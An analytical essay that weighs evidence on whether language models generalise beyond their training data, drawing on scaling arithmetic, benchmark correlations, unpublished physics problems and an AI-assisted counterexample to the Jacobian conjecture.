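The economist Tom Cunningham gives the strongest version of the locality hypothesis in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), which holds that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Cunningham sorts tasks by difficulty and rarity, and expects rarity to matter more for models than for people. His example is "chmess", a game like chess with slightly different rules. A person who plays chess well should be almost as good at chmess, but a model should be far worse at it than at chess, because its chess skill comes largely from imitation.

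The theory has an exception for rare tasks that split into common ones. Probably no document combines multiplying 132 by 832 with naming the capital of Bolivia, but a model can do each half. This large exception also covers the models that did base-7 sums by way of base 10 and the agents that wrote Python programs to produce their Brainfuck code. A model that can find such a method by itself has much of what people mean by general ability.

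Cunningham also uses the theory to explain why models fail at tasks that take people a long time, although the draft marks this argument for correction. A long task has more steps, so it is more likely to include a rare one. If each step has a 2% chance of being one the model can't do, the model will finish 82% of 10-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks. But a model that makes random errors on 2% of all steps, common or rare, would have the same success rates, so failures on long tasks don't favour the theory over random error.

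### Learning slowly and learning narrowly

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the use of what someone has already learned, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about something new. Some people who work on AI safety argue that models have plenty of crystallised intelligence but much less fluid intelligence than a person with the same test scores. Someone who does very well on a university entrance exam can usually learn most office jobs, but models reached that level on exams while remaining mediocre at many other tasks. Supporters of this view don't think models merely repeat text, and they concede that nobody has measured the balance between the two kinds of intelligence well.

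Puzzles designed to test fluid intelligence have not settled how closely models' abilities follow their training data. Recent models do well on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, noticed that Gemini 3's reasoning referred to the colours ARC-AGI normally uses, although its input contained only numbers. The training data evidently covered the format, but may not have included those particular puzzles.

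Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student, who does well after only 100 hours, will probably have the better career. In his view, models resemble the first student because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. Companies also take ideas for reinforcement learning from the tests they want their models to do well on, which would explain why models score better on tests than their usefulness would suggest.

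Sutskever is more cautious about pre-training. The corpus is so large that it's hard to tell how a model relies on it, and a mistake may only mean that the text happened to give less support on that point. He argues separately that people probably have a better general way of learning than models. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and walk so easily, but it can't have prepared them for algebra or programming. His conclusion may well be true, but it is weak evidence about what a model can do after training.

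In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng describes how companies improve their models piecemeal. If a company wants its model to write a certain programming language or discuss a niche in healthcare, its researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data on that subject, then clean and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated websites for it to practise on. Ng still expects rapid progress, partly because models generalise to a limited extent.

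All of these arguments mix the claim that models need far more examples than people do to learn a skill with the claim that models apply the skill more narrowly once they have learned it. A model that learns slowly could still end up with a broad ability, just as someone who takes twenty years to learn to cook may still be able to cook in any kitchen.

### Data as the source of progress

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that AI companies must expect their models to go on generalising poorly, because they are paying for practice environments that teach skills piecemeal, such as using a browser or building a financial model in Excel. This money would be wasted if models were about to learn such things on the job. Patel accepts that teaching a common tool once is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it, but doesn't think this applies to most of what people do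 at work. For example, a biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, given how one particular lab prepares its slides, and nobody will build a training set for that.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that training methods barely changed between 2022 and 2024, while models and datasets grew and the data got better. The research group Epoch AI suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

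In June 2026, Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* compared how much data people and models learn from. A person hears and reads roughly 200 million tokens before adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is roughly 50,000 to a million or more times as many. The human count leaves out what people see and touch, but blind and deaf people receive much less of this information and are just as intelligent.

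Larger models learn more from the same data, so size might close the gap. Patel's reply uses the loss formula from an earlier section, whose size term (A/N^α) and data term (B/D^β) are about equal when a developer splits the computing budget well. An infinitely large model gets rid of the size term, so it can afford a data term twice as large, which reduces the data it needs by a factor of about

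2^(1/β).

The factor is about 12 with the exponent of 0.28 that DeepMind first published for this formula, and about 4 with the more recent exponent of 0.51. Neither is close to the difference between models and people.

In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, accepts the gap but objects that it measures "the wrong loop". A trained model can also learn from its prompt, often from a few examples. Comparing that with an adult learning a new task would better test what pre-training has given the model.

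Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, then tested the role of data with small models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public corpora from the same years, and measured how much each improvement reduced the computation needed. At their largest budget, a model trained on the 2025 corpus needed a twelfth of the computation to match one trained on the 2019 corpus. The newer recipe reduced the computation by a factor of 3.7. These figures may be different for large models, because they have room for a lot of mediocre text and because some improvements to recipes only matter at large scale.

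One of Patel and Han's results is a sign of local learning. Training on the Pile, which includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and code, led to much lower scores than training on an older corpus of ordinary web pages. They suggest that little of this material helps with their tests, which are mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that scores rise when the corpus vocabulary matches the test vocabulary.

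But the main result is compatible with either hypothesis. Better data could supply more examples to store or teach a general procedure sooner. Patel also argues that open models can catch up within months because data is easy to copy from another model's answers. Training on those answers would teach a general skill just as easily as a narrow one.

### Two more recent discussions

Millidge, O'Neill and John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, discussed the future of AI research in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026). Asked what might prevent superintelligence by 2036, Millidge imagined models that master everything people put into a test or practice environment but never generalise well enough for real work. Millidge considers this unlikely because some generalisation from reinforcement learning is already visible. Schulman agreed that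 it could happen, and described a cycle in which a new model amazes its users, then seems dumb after a month or so, once they run into its weak points.

None of this directly concerns how local pre-trained skills are. The closest remark is in 张雅琦's Chinese summary of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), where Millidge estimates that mid-training on artificial reasoning data brings a model about 80% of the way to its final state, before the last stage of reinforcement learning begins. If so, much of a frontier model's reasoning skill comes from text that developers made for the purpose, and ordinary web pages may contribute less than the word "pre-training" suggests.

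In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

Patel's change of mind was about the pace of progress, and Patel's view of generalisation stayed mostly the same. Eleven days later Patel still called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence and said that models were worse than people at almost everything. The forecast depends on AI research being unusually suited to narrow systems, because that research consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable results. A model could then speed up the search for better learning methods without being a good general learner itself. So although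 the essay predicts very capable AI, it isn't evidence for the generality hypothesis.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

A model that beats another on a mathematics test will probably beat it on a law test too. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied this pattern across about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which Cunningham cites. They found that a few underlying quantities explain most of the differences in scores, and that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computation into those quantities.

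They used principal component analysis. This method first puts every test on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then looks for the weighted sum of tests on which the models differ most, which is the first component. The second component is the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Here is an invented example with four models:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law | First component | Second component |
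|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 45 | −1.82 | 0.63 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 55 | −1.28 | −0.63 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 75 | 1.28 | −0.63 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 65 | 1.82 | 0.63 |

Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with both coding and law, which have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. With all scores on the common scale, the first component is 0.61 × mathematics + 0.56 × coding + 0.56 × law. It works as an overall score and accounts for 82% of the variance. The second component is the difference between coding and law, divided by √2, and accounts for another 13%. It separates models that are strong at coding for their overall score from those that are strong at law.

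A large first component looks like a general ability, like the general factor psychologists find in people's test scores. On this reading, a better model has better procedures that help with every subject.

Cunningham prefers another interpretation, that the big companies all try to cover the same subjects, so a task close to one model's training data is also close to another's. If every company added more law and coding data each time it built a larger model, scores in the two subjects would rise together even if training on law never helped with coding, and the first component could be just as large.

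Recent developments make this reading more plausible. According to the Chinese summary, Schulman worries that all open-weight models now write like Claude because so many developers train on Claude's output. Models trained on the same model's output will tend to share its strengths, whether those strengths are local or general.

One way to look further is to remove the effect of training computation. Suppose that mathematics and law scores have a correlation of 0.80, and that each has a correlation of 0.90 with the logarithm of computation. The correlation that remains between models trained with equal computation is

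(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.90²) ≈ −0.05.

In this case scale explains the whole pattern, but we can't tell from this which reading is right, because general ability might be what grows with scale. The only way to show whether subjects are connected is to change the data for one and measure performance on the others. The experiments with code and with filtered medical text did this, and showed much less transfer than the correlations between benchmarks might suggest.

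### Fifty unpublished physics problems

If a model needs similar tasks in its training data, new research problems should be hard for it. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers, as far as they knew, nobody had published. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run code, answered 49 correctly at an average cost of under $3.

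The problems were new but usually close to published work. The group calls them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a slightly different case. One is to calculate a black string's Page time, a quantity from the study of black holes and information. A published paper has the solution to a similar problem in five-dimensional spacetime, while the new problem is set in four dimensions. The solver has to recognise the set-up from a terse description, adapt the equations, and solve them numerically, taking care at two points where they break down. A physicist who co-wrote the original paper needed about a day to do this.

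These results count against a strict version of the lookup table theory, in which a model can solve a problem only if its training corpus contains a nearly identical one. They are consistent with a looser version, because each problem closely resembles one in the literature and each step is common. These problems are similar to the altered tasks described earlier, but the best model hardly ever failed on them.

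Without web search, Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of the 50. Chandra and colleagues infer from the small effect of searching that leading models have memorised large parts of the literature. That seems likely for formulas that appear in many papers. However, a model might also work out a formula it can't recall, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which it did. The difference between 49 and 46 is also small enough to be due to chance.

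The test may make the models look better than they are. It scores only the final numbers, so an agent could get the right answer through a faulty argument, although the group chose answers that are hard to guess. Some experts also used AI tools to solve their own problems, and the group can't rule out that this leaked an answer.

Ability on these problems varies considerably between models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, solved 54% of them with web search and 50% without. The physics literature is largely available to every developer, so having similar tasks in the training corpus is apparently not enough for a model to solve these problems. Size and further training must also matter, as they did for the rare tasks in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

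### A counterexample in algebra

The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939, so no corpus contained a counterexample to copy. It concerns functions that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of several numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, any two inputs that are close enough together give different outputs. According to the conjecture, any two inputs then give different outputs, however far apart they are.

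A spiral staircase shows why this might fail for functions in general. Someone who moves a little way along the stairs always ends up above a different spot on the floor, but after a full turn they are above the spot where they started. Many mathematicians thought polynomials were too rigid to behave like this.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a polynomial function that does. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with a proof checker, and record that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the function. It turns three numbers (x, y, z) into these three:

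- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), which readers can check by hand. For the second point, 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easy to check but was hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the Jacobian determinant of three polynomials of degree seven can have degree as high as 18. More than 1,300 of the determinant's coefficients must be zero, but the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed.

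Tao also gives an explanation that other mathematicians worked out afterwards. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes to the linear one. Multiplying the factors therefore gives the same cubic for three different pairs. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots also move only slightly, so it stays clear which root belonged to the linear factor. Multiplication is like the staircase, in that nearby inputs have different outputs even though three inputs overall share each output. Surprisingly, a certain slice of this construction can be rewritten as ordinary three-dimensional space.

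Factoring polynomials is among the most common topics in mathematical text. A supporter of the lookup table theory could correctly say that the model combined common ingredients, but mathematicians had known those ingredients for as long as the conjecture had existed without combining them this way. If the theory covers any new combination of familiar steps, it also covers nearly everything that people call original mathematics. The explanation came later, so it is also unknown whether the model followed this route.

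In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a mathematics blogger reports asking Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the announcement. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. A model's knowledge of facts ends with its training data unless it looks something up, but its learned skills can produce results that weren't in that data.

### Weaknesses that remain

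Complaints about models go out of date quickly. Sutskever's main example, from 2025, was a coding model that fixed one bug by bringing back another, again and again, and it may no longer be typical. The autumn of 2026 offers better evidence:

- *PHYRD* (2026) asks models to reproduce 63 published derivations in theoretical physics and to analyse 43 problems in which a theoretical condition has changed. The remaining failures include missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of a theory, as well as errors in algebra.
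- *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports gaps on 75 problems in quantum field theory, from hard graduate level to easy research level.
- Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Physicists also have to build theories and ask good questions, and a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in that process.
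- Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics.

Some recorded failures are due to flaws in the tests. Two *TheoPhysEval* problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the grading key allows for the agents' choices. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded the answers and found broken evaluations, as well as models scoring close to the maximum on leading benchmarks.

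The remaining weaknesses don't simply track how rare a topic is in the pre-training data. Text on the Page time of black strings must be far scarcer than text on video editing, yet models handle the first and struggle with the second. Whether an answer can be checked seems to explain more. A company can reward a model thousands of times for a correct number, but it has no such signal for a well-paced film or a promising question. Cunningham could reply that this kind of practice is also training data, so video editing is still rare in a model's training. That may be right, but the claim would then be about all of a model's training rather than its pre-training corpus.

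### What these successes can't show

Frontier models have had a lot of reinforcement learning, and they can spend a long time on a problem. The Jacobian result could therefore reflect pre-training, later reinforcement learning on mathematics, or a long search, and outside researchers can't separate their effects. A search helps most when answers are easy to check, because enough attempts can then make success likely even if each has only a tiny chance. But pre-training and reinforcement learning must have raised that chance far above that of a blind search, or no realistic number of attempts would have been enough.

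To isolate the effect of pre-training, a company would have to give the base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts as the finished model. If the base model solved some of the problems, that would show the ability was already there after pre-training. If it solved none, the result would be harder to interpret, because base models are poor at working as agents, whatever knowledge they contain.

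The lookup table theory has a different problem, which is that it can be made to fit any result afterward. If a model solves a task, someone can always find a training document that seems similar enough, and if it fails, someone can say that the closest document was too different. To test the theory, researchers would have to choose a measure of similarity and decide how many common steps a task may combine before it counts as new. They would then have to predict which new tasks a model will solve before running it.

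Cunningham's comparison with people is easier to test. Suppose that people solve 70% of a set of chess puzzles and 60% of matching chmess puzzles, while a model solves 95% and 40%. The new rules lower people's score by 10 points and the model's by 55, which is the pattern the theory predicts. Most studies of altered tasks have not measured how much people's scores change.

### General relativity from old text

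Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Patel suggests a harder version using only text up to 1700.

The two dates make for very different tests. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and Einstein's idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration. Mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allows. A model starting from 1911 would have to recognize that these pieces fit together. Nearly all of this was unknown in 1700, so a model starting from then would first have to rediscover two centuries of physics and mathematics without any experiments.

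The 1911 version also has a built-in check. In that year Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory gives about 1.75, and astronomers didn't measure the effect until 1919. A model that copied the existing literature would answer 0.83. Mercury's orbit is a weaker check, because a model could adjust its equations to fit a number it had already read.

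This test would be difficult to run. Talkie's corpus extends far too late. TypewriterLM's comes closer, but it is small and contains some later text, and a single page on relativity could spoil the result. Much of the important physics was written in German. The model would probably need reinforcement learning to reason at length, and practice problems written today could introduce modern ideas. The prompt could also introduce them, since whoever writes it knows the answer, and just asking whether gravity might be geometric would give away most of it.

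A failure would prove little, because almost no physicist of the time found the theory either. A success without hints would be much more informative than models' solutions to physics problems so far, because the model's corpus could not contain a finished version of the theory to adapt.
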